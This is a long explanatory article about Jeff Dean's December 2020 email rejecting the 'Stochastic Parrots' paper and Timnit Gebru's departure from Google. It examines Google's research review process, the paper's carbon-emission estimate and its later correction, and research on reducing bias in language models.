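# Jeff Dean's December 2020 email on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Google's publication bar

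## The email and the events that led to it

On 3 December 2020, Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, emailed Google Research staff about Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led the company's Ethical AI team until the evening before. Gebru and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, programs that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text. Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that Gebru had resigned, but Gebru said Google had fired her.

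The email leaked the same day. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published the full text, along with a message that Gebru had sent to colleagues two days earlier. When Fortune asked Google about the case, the company referred the magazine to the leaked copy, as Kahn reported in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* (2020). On 4 December Dean published the email himself as part of a longer document, the expanded statement, where he also explained how Google reviews research before publication.

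*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a Wired article, describes the people involved and the months before the email. Dean had co-founded Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI lab. Gebru joined the lab from Microsoft in September 2018, some months after she and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial face-analysis services were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that generates language from images, had started the Ethical AI team in 2017 and ran it with Gebru. Both women reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Brain researcher. Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research who ranked above Bengio, told Gebru to withdraw the paper. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, was Gebru's main collaborator outside Google.

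### The paper and Google's interest in its subject

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* surveys earlier studies and reports no new experiments. The draft that Bender gave to the reporters behind MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* had 128 references. The paper sets out four risks. The first is that training ever larger models takes so much electricity and money that the benefits go mostly to wealthy organisations, while climate change falls hardest on poor communities. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, slides for a talk on the paper, Bender (2021) gave the examples of the Maldives and Sudan, which are threatened by rising seas and floods, though nobody builds large models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The second risk is in the training data. Text from the web over-represents the people who write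 most of it (about two thirds of Reddit's American users are men), and it preserves older ways of speaking about race and gender that social movements are trying to change. The authors argued that data on this scale are impossible to document, so nobody can be held to account for what they contain.

The third concern in "Stochastic Parrots" was misdirected research. Companies can make money from models that manipulate language well, so effort goes into those models instead of systems that might understand language or that work from small, carefully chosen collections of text. The last concern was that fluent output misleads people. "Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a parrot because it strings words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning, and human readers supply the meaning themselves. Its fluency makes disinformation easy to produce and hides mistakes.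 The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software mistranslated "good morning" in his post as "attack them". Its recommendations include collecting only as much data as a team can document, counting energy use when judging a model, and thinking through the worst cases before building one.

Google had a large commercial interest in this technology. Its researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind later language models, in 2017 and built the large language model BERT in 2018. In October 2019, Dean and two executives from the search division told reporters that BERT was helping Google's search engine understand long queries. When a journalist asked whether the advertising team used it too, one of the executives answered, "I'm sure they must be applying it." Search brought in $26.3 billion in a single quarter of 2020, according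 to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. The draft of Stochastic Parrots mentioned BERT more than a dozen times, though Simonite noted that it mentioned GPT-3, a rival model from OpenAI, about as often.

### From the first message to the last

Gebru and Mitchell later wrote in *We warned Google* that they became concerned about large language models in early 2020. That September they learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology. Two other teams working on responsible AI had attended, but nobody had invited theirs. The same month Gebru wrote to Bender to ask whether she had published anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and the two agreed to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of the Ethical AI team.

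The paper originally had seven authors: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Five of them worked at Google, which matches Dean's reference to Gebru and "four fellow Googlers". The version published in March 2021 lists only Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Mitchell.

Senior people at Google knew about the paper early. In October Dean gave Gebru a glowing annual review and encouraged her to work with other teams on making language software consistent with the company's AI principles. She replied that she was drafting a paper with Bender and others. Dean wrote back that the subject was not his area of expertise but that he would learn from reading the paper. Gebru also told the communications department about it and, by her own account, sent it to more than 30 researchers for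 comment.

The date of the internal approval is slightly uncertain. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later. The authors then sent it to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that Gebru had helped to found. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, the organisers of the petition, an open letter supporting Gebru, dated the approval to five weeks before Google's leadership decided against the paper. Counting back five weeks from Kacholia's order gives the middle of October, about a week later than Vice's date. The petition's organisers may have been rounding, or they may have placed the decision some days before Gebru heard of it. An approval in September fits neither account, and it would leave the authors a few weeks at most between Gebru's first message to Bender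 and a finished draft.

In the third week of November, a video meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it was due to start. At the meeting, Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalled that Kacholia said product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why. On Thanksgiving Day, Bengio read Gebru the feedback document, a confidential list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send her. Gebru replied the next day with a six-page document asking how she might revise the paper instead of withdrawing it. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia wrote again, asking for confirmation that the authors would either withdraw the paper or remove its Google affiliations.

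Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In one, she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions about the review, and that otherwise she would leave after a transition period. In the other, sent to an internal mailing list called Brain Women and Allies, she complained that the organisation had hired only "14% or so women this year", that its leaders faced no consequences for this, and that managers had ordered her to retract a paper without any real discussion. She advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because it made no difference, and to look for ways to pressure the company from outside.

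The following night, while Gebru was in Austin on a road trip, one of the people she managed messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She found an email in her personal inbox from Kacholia, who had rejected the conditions and ended her employment immediately. Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Dean wrote to the research staff the next morning.

### The claims in the email

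Dean presented the email as a correction to "speculation and misunderstanding on social media". He called Gebru a respected researcher and said that Google had approved dozens of papers by her and her Google co-authors. He also reminded staff that internal review often leads to changes, and that reviewers sometimes find a paper unsuitable for submission at all. His account of the dispute comes down to eight claims:

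1. The authors shared the paper for review only a day before its deadline, although Google requires two weeks for this sort of review.
2. The paper received approval and went to the conference before the reviewers had given their feedback.
3. A "cross functional team" then reviewed it "as part of our regular process", and the authors learned that it had fallen short of the bar and why.
4. The authors discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research "showing much greater efficiencies".
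5. They raised concerns about bias in language models but did not take into account recent research on reducing it.
6. Gebru responded by setting conditions for staying at Google. One was that the company reveal everyone whom Dean and Kacholia had consulted about the paper, and the exact feedback.
7. She wrote that if Google did not meet the conditions she would leave and work on an end date, and Google accepted "her decision to resign".
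8. That same week she had written to hundreds of employees, telling them to stop work on critical diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Dean asked them not to stop.

Parts of Dean's email are less specific than a summary suggests. He did not identify who approved the paper in October or name any study it had missed. He gave efficiency and bias as two examples of a broader complaint, that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", so he may have had other objections in mind. He was more direct about responsibility, describing the outcome as a decision that "Megan and I ultimately made", but he did not say who had advised them. Six months later, Simonite still could not establish exactly who had wanted the paper stopped, or why.

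### The expanded statement

When Dean posted the longer document on 4 December, he said on Twitter that he wanted to share the email and "some thoughts on our research process"; The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher* (2020) reproduced the tweet. The most consequential of those thoughts was that Google's internal review aimed to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in the rigour and thoughtfulness of its checks before publication. MIT Technology Review quoted this line as part of the email, but it does not appear in the text that Platformer printed, so Dean must have added it for the public version. In the email, he had told staff that the paper missed a bar, without saying how high the bar was or what kind of review had set it. He was now claiming a standard close to that of a scientific journal, and outsiders could compare Google's handling of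 the paper with the way journals handle theirs.

Dean also broadened his criticism of the paper. His email had pointed to gaps in two bodies of research, but in the public version he objected to the balance of the whole paper. According to Dave and Dastin's summary for Reuters later that month, he objected that "Stochastic Parrots" dwelt on potential harms without discussing the efforts under way to address them.

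In the rest of the statement, Dean defended Google's record. He said that the company supported scholarship on AI ethics and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the past year, among more than 1,000 projects in all. He also conceded that too many checks and balances in the review of papers "can become cumbersome", and said Google was working to improve the process.

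The petition eventually received about 7,000 signatures, roughly 2,700 of them from Google employees, by AIWI's count. On 7 December, Gebru's colleagues published the staff letter, in which they disputed Dean's account point by point.

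## How the paper was reviewed: staff testimony and internal records

As part of his case, Dean wrote that the reviewers had too little notice, that the paper was submitted before they had answered, and that the review that followed was "part of our regular process". Gebru's colleagues, who put their own papers through the same review system, answered him in the staff letter with figures from that system.

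### What the reviewers normally checked

Google researchers who want to publish outside the company first enter the paper in PubApprove, an internal approval system. VentureBeat, which covered the staff letter, reported that nearly 30 colleagues assessed "Stochastic Parrots" before it entered PubApprove, and that an expert in the subject and Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, approved it. Information Age (2020) put the number of colleagues at 28. Gebru had told public relations and policy staff about the project about two months before the dispute, according to her message of 1 December, which Fortune (2020) covered. She also mentioned it to Marian Croak, an engineering executive who sat on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Croak asked for a copy, Simonite reported, but the dispute broke out before Gebru could send one.

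VentureBeat dated the first approval to September, but The Verge's *Timnit Gebru’s team at Google is going public with their side of the story* (2020) puts it shortly after midnight on 8 October, within a day of submission. The later date fits Dean's complaint about short notice. Gebru first contacted the public relations and policy staff in September, which may explain the earlier date.

Google's researchers and managers disagreed about what the review was for. Nicolas Le Roux, an AI researcher in Google's Montreal office, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and "never for the quality of the literature review". He also tweeted that the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules and then decide when, and against whom, to enforce them. Dean described a much broader review in his expanded statement, writing that reviewers from across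 the company made sure a paper gave a full enough picture and took account of the latest relevant research.

Both men could be right if Google reviewed some papers more strictly than others, and there is evidence that it did. Google published its first paper on fairness in machine learning in 2016, a couple of weeks before Margaret Mitchell joined the company, after months of internal debate about whether to discuss discrimination by software publicly at all. Mitchell's first paper there was about making smile detection work equally well across races and genders. She had chosen smiles partly because they seemed a cheerful subject, but she still sat through rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to handle gender and race. So Google was giving papers on social harms extra scrutiny well before 2020. In these two cases, though, the company worried about how the subject would look, and Simonite's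 account does not mention missing citations.

According to MIT Technology Review, the people who cast doubt on Dean's account included William Fitzgerald, a former public relations manager at Google. Fitzgerald wrote on Twitter that reviewing research papers had been part of his job. He said his team often received more papers than it could read in time and never punished researchers for skipping the process. He was describing the public relations check, which was only one part of the review, and he had left Google before Gebru submitted her paper.

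### The two-week rule

The staff who wrote the letter did not deny that Google had a two-week guideline. They wrote that there was "no hard requirement" to give that much notice, and that managers applied the policy "unevenly and discriminatorily". In support, they reported that just under half of the papers in the PubApprove system arrived with a day's notice or less, and that 41% of approvals came after the deadline.

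Of the two figures, only the share of papers submitted with a day's notice or less bears on Dean's complaint, because it measures when authors submitted and "Stochastic Parrots" falls into that group. The 41% counts papers approved after the deadline, which could happen because the authors submitted late or because the approver was slow. If 41% of approvals came after the deadline, at most 59% could have come right before it, so The Verge's report that the "vast majority" did cannot be correct. Vice, reporting on the same letter, wrote "most", which is possible.

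If the count is accurate, Google often did not enforce the two-week rule. "Stochastic Parrots" followed the process more closely than many papers did, because by Dean's own account it was approved before it went to the conference. If a day was too short for a proper review, the person with the authority to approve the paper could have refused, and Dean's email does not explain why that person approved it instead.

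Dean could still answer these figures. He wrote that Google required two weeks "for this sort of review", and he may have meant a wider check that only papers on sensitive subjects receive. The letter's percentages, as the press reported them, cover all papers in PubApprove together. A paper on a faster sorting algorithm, for example, can probably be approved overnight without objection. To answer Dean fully, the staff would have needed the notice periods for papers on bias or on technology in Google's main products, and the press reports of the letter don't give that breakdown. In addition, Gebru's colleagues compiled the figures while campaigning on her behalf.

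The figures also don't explain why Google singled out this paper. If nearly half of all papers arrived as late as Gebru's, lateness alone did not set it apart. Lateness could explain why the objections came after submission, but that explanation is weak because about six weeks passed between the approval and Kacholia's order to retract the paper, three times the two weeks Dean said his reviewers needed.

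Simonite reported two other explanations from people who knew the company, neither supported by documents. An employee with experience of the review process said resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Others suspected a turf war, in which responsible AI groups with closer ties to product teams thought Gebru's team was encroaching on their subject.

### The feedback document

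The staff letter's more serious complaint was about what happened after the approval. The staff wrote that Google's leaders gave no written feedback, and that the researchers could not discuss the objections with anyone who had raised them and had no chance to revise the paper. The conference's deadline for final versions was more than a month away. Conferences set this deadline so that researchers can make corrections after peer review, and citing a few missing studies is among the easiest. Emily Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was "very open" to hearing which other references the paper should include.

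Dean had written that the authors "were given feedback about why" the paper fell short. His statement and the one in the letter can both be true, because Gebru did receive feedback, but only orally. Bengio read her the feedback document on 26 November, a day before the deadline for withdrawing the paper. In her message to colleagues, Gebru asked whether any of them had ever received feedback on a paper "through a privileged and confidential document to HR".

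The document's contents are known mainly from Gebru's memory and the notes she took at the time, which she described to Simonite. She said it contained no specific edits. The objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak about the technology. The document also included a statement that all of Google's own uses of large language models were "engineered to avoid" the problems described in the paper. Gebru called her six-page reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still did not know whose objections she was answering.

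The reasons in Dean's email partly overlap with these. He objected that the paper had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. A reader who knew that research might well find the paper too bleak, so his complaint could be a more precise version of the one Bengio read out. Dean's expanded statement is even closer to Gebru's account of the document. Information Age quoted him as writing that describing risks without pointing to ways of reducing them "misses the mark on helping with these problems". But his email does not include the claim that Google had engineered its own products to avoid these problems. That claim concerns the company's reputation more than the quality of a literature survey, and outside scholars would have had little means of checking it.

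If Gebru's notes are complete, Google objected to the paper's tone when it spoke to her on 26 November, but told its staff a week later that the problem was the citations. Her notes may be incomplete, because she took them while someone read a document aloud to her. Google could settle the matter by publishing that document. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, cautions that Simonite's article seems to rest mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's side of the story.

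Google told Simonite that managers had not been more open with Gebru because they feared she would spread the feedback around the company. She did write to an internal mailing list about the dispute, but that was five days after Bengio read her the document, so it cannot have been the original cause of the fear. A worry about leaks could explain why managers did not send her the document, but it does not explain why nobody who had raised the objections would discuss them with her, or why Kacholia repeated the order to withdraw after Gebru had sent six pages of questions.

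Dean had said that Google aimed to rival peer-reviewed journals. Journals usually keep reviewers' names secret, so Google was following ordinary scientific practice when it refused to tell Gebru whom Dean and Kacholia had consulted. But Gebru had also asked for the exact feedback, as the passage of Dean's email quoted by Dice (2020) confirms. A journal sends authors the reviewers' comments in writing without being asked, and often invites them to revise and reply. Other researchers at Google told Simonite that papers on AI fairly often proved sensitive inside the company, but that authors could usually work through their managers' objections.

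### The sensitive topics review

Later in December, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had added another check that year, a sensitive topics review. It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects, including China, Israel, the oil industry, religion, location data and bias in Google's own services. The policy took effect in June 2020, according to Android Central's *Google wanted AI researchers to 'strike a positive tone' on the company*, so it was in force when Gebru submitted her paper in October.

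That article's title comes from one of the cases Dave and Dastin uncovered. A senior manager reviewing a study of recommendation systems, the software that picks which videos or articles to show a user, told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed their references to Google's products, which in an earlier draft had included YouTube. According to Fudzilla's summary of Reuters' reporting, reviewers demanded changes to at least three AI papers so that they would not cast Google's technology in a negative light. Google promised its scientists "substantial" freedom on its website, but Mitchell told Reuters that this kind of interference was "getting into a serious problem of censorship".

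Dave and Dastin tried to find out whether "Stochastic Parrots" also went through this review, but could not. It plausibly did, because the paper discussed bias in a technology that Google's search engine used, and Dean's "cross functional team" sounds like the mix of departments that the policy brought in. If so, Dean could fairly say that the team had followed a regular process, though one only a few months old and unfamiliar to many staff. If not, the team rejected the paper under rules that Google has never described. The objections Gebru remembered are consistent with either possibility. A complaint that a paper is too bleak is close to a request for a more positive tone, but the recommendation study's researchers were allowed to change their wording and publish.

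Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had a similar experience soon afterwards. In a long internal email, he complained about changes that company lawyers had made to a different paper on large language models, which came out after Gebru's dismissal. According to the email, as Simonite described it, the changes played down the problems that the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology. Carlini compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". He had no part in Gebru's dispute, so his case suggests that Google's lawyers were sensitive to the subject of large language models whoever was writing about it. Their concerns did not always lead to a ban, since Carlini's paper was published.

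### How the rules changed

In February 2021, after an internal investigation into Gebru's departure, Google promised to fix the process. AIWI lists changes to the review of sensitive research among the results. In a leaked recording of an hour-long staff meeting, Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help scientists navigate the reviews. Fudzilla reported that everyone would have it by the end of June and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted at the same meeting that the sensitive topics review was confusing.

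This system was simpler for most researchers but probably stricter for anyone writing a paper like "Stochastic Parrots". Dean told researchers that they would receive firmer guidance on Google's research goals and priorities. A source at the company later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other staff with relevant expertise. If managers had consulted those people before October 2020, Gebru would have heard the objections before she submitted the paper, but she would also have had to satisfy the departments whose products she was criticising.

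Critics wanted checks that Google did not control. Within a week of Gebru's dismissal, some computer scientists were refusing to review Google's papers for conferences, which rely on volunteer reviewers. A group of Google employees later urged conferences to refuse any paper that corporate lawyers had edited, VentureBeat reported. In April 2021, several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal made a milder proposal that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. Google could still have reviewed papers as it liked, but readers would have known about lawyers' changes like the ones Carlini described.

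Google cited its publication standards again in 2022. The year before, its researchers had published a paper in *Nature* on using AI to lay out the components of a computer chip. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher, led a group that wrote a critique disputing the results. Google declined to publish the critique and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google Research, told The New York Times that the company had investigated the critique's technical claims and that the critique did not meet its standards for publication. The wording is very close to Dean's, and in both cases the paper would have been awkward for Google. But Chatterjee's group disputed specific measurements that other engineers could check, whereas a complaint that a survey is unbalanced depends much more on the reviewer's judgement.

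Commercial rivalry gave Google another reason to hold papers back. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google required additional approval before its staff could publish relevant AI research. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reported that some employees feared rivals would publish first, while others feared managers could use the rule to quietly bury controversial work, with "Stochastic Parrots" as the obvious precedent. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, formed by merging Google Brain with DeepMind, had tightened its vetting further and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

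## Whether the paper ignored relevant research: its text and later measurements

Dean gave two examples of research he said the paper neglected, one on efficiency and one on bias. Readers can compare both with the paper's current reference list, but that list is longer than the one Google's reviewers saw.

### The draft and the published paper

The authors never officially released the draft that Google rejected. Bender asked MIT Technology Review not to print its copy because she and her co-authors did not want such an early version to circulate. The draft had 128 references, and WIRED, which also saw it in December 2020, said it was 12 pages long. The version published in March 2021 has 158 references and 14 pages. Its footnotes record visits to websites on 18 and 21 January, so the authors were still revising it seven weeks after Dean's email. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic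 Parrots*, wrote that he had read an earlier draft and that the final version was "much improved in many ways".

Because of these revisions, the published text is only partial evidence of what the draft cited. A study missing from the published paper was almost certainly missing from the draft too, since authors criticized for citing too little had no reason to delete citations. But a study cited in the published paper may be one of the thirty or so added in revision.

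The length of the reference list also doesn't settle whether the paper ignored relevant research. The blog post *On Google and intellectual freedom* points out that computer science papers rarely cite more than 100 works, and argues that Dean therefore needed to explain his complaint about coverage more fully. But its author concedes that a long list can still miss a whole field.

### What the authors cited on energy

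Dean's claim that the authors had "disregarded" later research on efficiency was too strong, even as a description of the draft. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several efforts to reduce the size of language models and the computation they need, but argued that these efforts had not gone far enough.

The published version has more detail. In section 2, Bender and her co-authors describe distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computation. One of the distillation papers they cite is by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. Bender and her co-authors acknowledge that some of the smaller models match or beat the original BERT, but object that these models still need large amounts of data and computing power.

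Section 3 covers calls for restraint. It cites "Green AI", in which Roy Schwartz and colleagues sampled papers from three leading conferences and found that most presented better accuracy as their main contribution and none presented efficiency as theirs. The section also covers software for measuring a program's energy use and advice to run experiments in regions with clean electricity.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which has Dean among its nine authors, gives some idea of what he may have found missing from "Stochastic Parrots". It cites several works that were available before October 2020 and that "Stochastic Parrots" does not cite. One, by Eric Masanet and colleagues, found that the world's data centres used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Another, by Danny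 Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that algorithms had become so much more efficient that training an image-recognition program to a fixed level of accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. "Stochastic Parrots" does cite an earlier article that Hernandez co-wrote, on the 300,000-fold growth in the computation behind the largest models.

The most serious gap concerns sparse models, which use only a small part of their network for each word they process. Dean had co-written a paper on the technique in 2017. "Stochastic Parrots" mentions two sparse Google models, GShard and Switch-C, but only as examples of how large models had become. It states that "environmental impact scales with model size" and measures size partly by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. That number is a poor guide to a sparse model's energy use, because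 most of the parameters are not used for any given word, so a reviewer could fairly have asked for a paragraph on this.

### The 284-tonne figure

Section 3 also contains an estimate that turned out to be badly wrong. Bender and her co-authors took it from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum. They wrote that training one model with neural architecture search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 5 tonnes a year for the average person. MIT Technology Review included the same estimate in its account of the draft and compared it to the lifetime emissions of five cars.

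Neural architecture search is an automated way to look for better neural network designs. Google researchers ran the search in question, trying about 15,000 candidate designs and finding one that they named the Evolved Transformer. Strubell's team estimated the search's emissions from the published description, assuming ordinary graphics chips in an average American data centre, but did not run the search themselves. "Stochastic Parrots" repeats their number and also misdescribes their work by saying that "the authors trained" the model.

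Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the original search, reconstructed the estimate. Strubell's team had multiplied the number of chips, the number of training steps, the hours per step and the emissions per chip-hour.

8 × 979,000,000 × 0.00028 × 0.2855 pounds ≈ 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes

The number of steps was right, but each step was much smaller than Strubell's team had assumed. To save time and money, the Google researchers had tested their candidates on a reduced version of the task and scaled up only the winners. The smaller model needed 2.3 times less computation per step. They had also cut the batch, the amount of text that the model processes in each step, from 32,768 word fragments to 4,096, so one chip could do the work of eight. Together these changes reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7:

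1 × 979,000,000 × 0.00012 × 0.2855 pounds ≈ 33,500 pounds, or 15.2 tonnes

The rest of the correction comes from the hardware and data centre used for the search. Google ran it on its own AI chips, which used 3.3 times less energy than graphics chips would have. Its data centre in Georgia used an extra 10% of energy for cooling and other overheads, compared with 58% in the average American centre. The local electricity was slightly dirtier than the national average, so the saving did not come from cleaner power. The final figure is 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate and about the same as three passengers' round trips between San Francisco and New York.

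A search also differs from training because engineers run it once for a type of problem, and anyone can then train models using the design it finds. Patterson and colleagues compared the search to the computer simulations behind a new LED bulb, whose energy use nobody would count again for every bulb made. Training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer emitted only 2.4 kilograms. Google later used the design in its chatbot Meena, and the researchers estimated that this saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted.

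### How far the correction supports Dean

*A.I.'s carbon footprint is big, but easy to reduce, Google researchers say* (Kahn, 2021) and VentureBeat's *Google-led paper pushes back against claims of AI inefficiency* both linked the new study to the dispute over Gebru's paper. The correction supports part of Dean's complaint, since section 3 of "Stochastic Parrots" overstated the emissions of its most striking example by a factor of 88. But the correction appeared in April 2021, more than four months after his email and a month after the conference, so the paper could not have cited it. Google's own researchers could have known in 2020 that the estimate was wrong, and any reviewer who did know could have told Gebru. By her account, the feedback document contained no specific edits.

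Patterson and colleagues did not treat the mistake as careless, and they agreed that the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered over several parts of the original Google paper. They supported a recommendation by Strubell's team that researchers publish how many chips they used and how long training took, and urged researchers to report energy use and emissions too. They thanked Strubell for suggesting that they add figures for recent large models. They also wrote that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had raised "several legitimate issues".

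In a later Twitter thread, Strubell accepted that Dean's figures were "technically more correct" than hers, but said this was mainly because he had access to private Google data. She also objected to senior researchers repeatedly bringing up an old estimate she had made as a graduate student. Her explanation is only partly right. Information about Google's chips and data centre accounts for a factor of about five in the gap between the figures, but the larger factor, 18.7, comes from details that Google had published, although they were easy to miss.

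The figures that Strubell asked for support the paper's argument more than her defence of the old estimate does. The table gives Patterson and colleagues' estimates, before subtracting any clean energy that Google bought to match its use.

| Computation | Parameters (billions) | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | 0.064 per candidate | 7.5 | 3.2 |
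| GShard-600B (Google, sparse) | 619 | 24 | 4.8 |
| T5 (Google) | 11 | 86 | 47 |
| Switch Transformer (Google, sparse) | 1,500 | 179 | 72 |
| Meena (Google) | 2.6 | 232 | 96 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 1,287 | 552 |

Training GPT-3 emitted almost twice as much as the discredited 284 tonnes. Kahn compared its emissions to those of 120 cars driven for a year, and Meena's to the power use of more than 17 homes. Bender and her co-authors were right that training a large language model could emit hundreds of tonnes, but they chose a bad example. GPT-3 would have been a stronger example than the search, though nobody had yet published a measurement of its emissions.

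The table also supports Dean's point about efficiency. GShard has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet training it produced about 1/115 of the emissions. The comparison is imperfect because GShard translates between languages and GPT-3 is a general-purpose text generator, but it shows that parameter count can be a misleading guide to emissions.

### Energy use since 2021

Dean and his colleagues predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2022) that total emissions from training would stop growing and then fall within the decade if the whole field adopted efficient models, specialised chips, cloud data centres and locations with clean power. They reported that GLaM, a sparse Google language model, had outperformed GPT-3 while emitting 14 times less in training. They also listed "Stochastic Parrots"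 among the papers that had passed on the faulty estimate, and called this "understandable".

Part of their evidence for the prediction was a measurement showing that machine learning used between 10% and 15% of Google's energy in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. But Google's total consumption rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so if machine learning's share stayed the same, the energy it used grew by about a quarter in a year. Strubell, who often cites the study for its measurements, called the claim in its title "unsupported".

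Emissions from training the largest models have since risen sharply. Meta estimated that training the biggest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, emitted 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent before counting its renewable energy purchases, about 16 times the figure for GPT-3. One model cannot refute a prediction about where the whole field will be by 2030, but it shows that developers used much of their efficiency gains to train larger models.

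Most of the energy now goes into answering users, which by 2021 already made up more than half of Google's energy use for machine learning. Bender and her co-authors had warned that this energy use might "greatly outweigh that of training in the long run". In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e, and that the energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, objected to the use of the median. A minority of prompts that set off long chains of reasoning could account for much of the total energy without changing the median. Google did not publish the total, and its figure leaves out training.

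In its 2025 environmental report, Google put its 2024 emissions at 51% above their 2019 level, by the measure it uses for its climate target. The figure covers the whole company, including the manufacture of its equipment, so only part of the rise comes from AI. In 2024, ITPro's *Google DeepMind's chief scientist says AI energy use not as bad* reported Dean as saying that Google was waiting for new clean energy suppliers to come online and that its systems also needed to be more efficient. He was right in 2020 that each unit of computation was becoming much more efficient, but "Stochastic Parrots" raised concerns about total emissions, which have since risen at Google.

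### Research on reducing bias

Dean's complaint about bias is harder to test because he did not name a study. MIT Technology Review reported that the draft cited work on measuring bias, but the article does not mention any cited work on reducing it.

The best-known candidate for relevant research that the paper ignored is *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, by Kellie Webster and colleagues at Google. Models such as BERT tend to associate certain jobs with men or women. Webster's team tried to reduce this by adding copies of training sentences with the genders swapped, and by randomly switching off more of the network during training so that it relied less on any single association. Both methods weakened the stereotypes with little loss of accuracy. "Stochastic Parrots" does not cite this paper, but Webster's team posted it in mid-October 2020, a few days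 after Gebru had submitted hers for approval. Gebru and her co-authors would have had to learn of it inside Google or add it later. "Stochastic Parrots" does cite another paper that Webster co-wrote, which found that BERT links disability with negative language.

Other relevant research was available in time to be cited. When Patterson and colleagues wrote that large models need "careful attention to issues of fairness and bias", they cited Google's work on reducing gender bias in its translation service, from 2018 and April 2020, and a 2019 study on making text classifiers treat groups alike. The published "Stochastic Parrots" cites none of these. Dean was right on this narrow point, because the paper devoted far more space to showing that bias existed than to technical methods for removing it.

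Bender and her co-authors did discuss mitigation, though, and explained why they doubted it. Developers often clean their training data by deleting any page that contains a word from a list of about 400 obscenities and slurs. The co-authors pointed out that this also removes pages written by and for gay and transgender people, who use some of those words differently. They noted that automatic toxicity detectors give higher scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalised group, and that an auditor has to know in advance which groups to check. They proposed choosing and documenting training data carefully from the beginning. They also cited a 2020 study by Samuel Gehman and colleagues, who tested several ways of stopping language models from producing toxic text and found that none was foolproof.

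Experts outside Google shared these doubts. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told WIRED that removing bias was "still work in progress because the bias takes many forms". His institute had produced some of the research that the draft cited.

More recent work supports him. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight models that their developers had trained to avoid prejudice. The models generally rejected stereotypes when asked directly. The researchers then adapted a psychological test in which people reveal associations by pairing words, and found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in the eight models' combined answers. Developers have since replaced these models, so the study does not measure bias in current ones, but it shows that methods far more elaborate than those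 of 2020 had hidden some biases without removing them. A paragraph on mitigation would have made "Stochastic Parrots" more complete, but the research available then gave little reason to change the paper's conclusion.

### Peer review and missing citations

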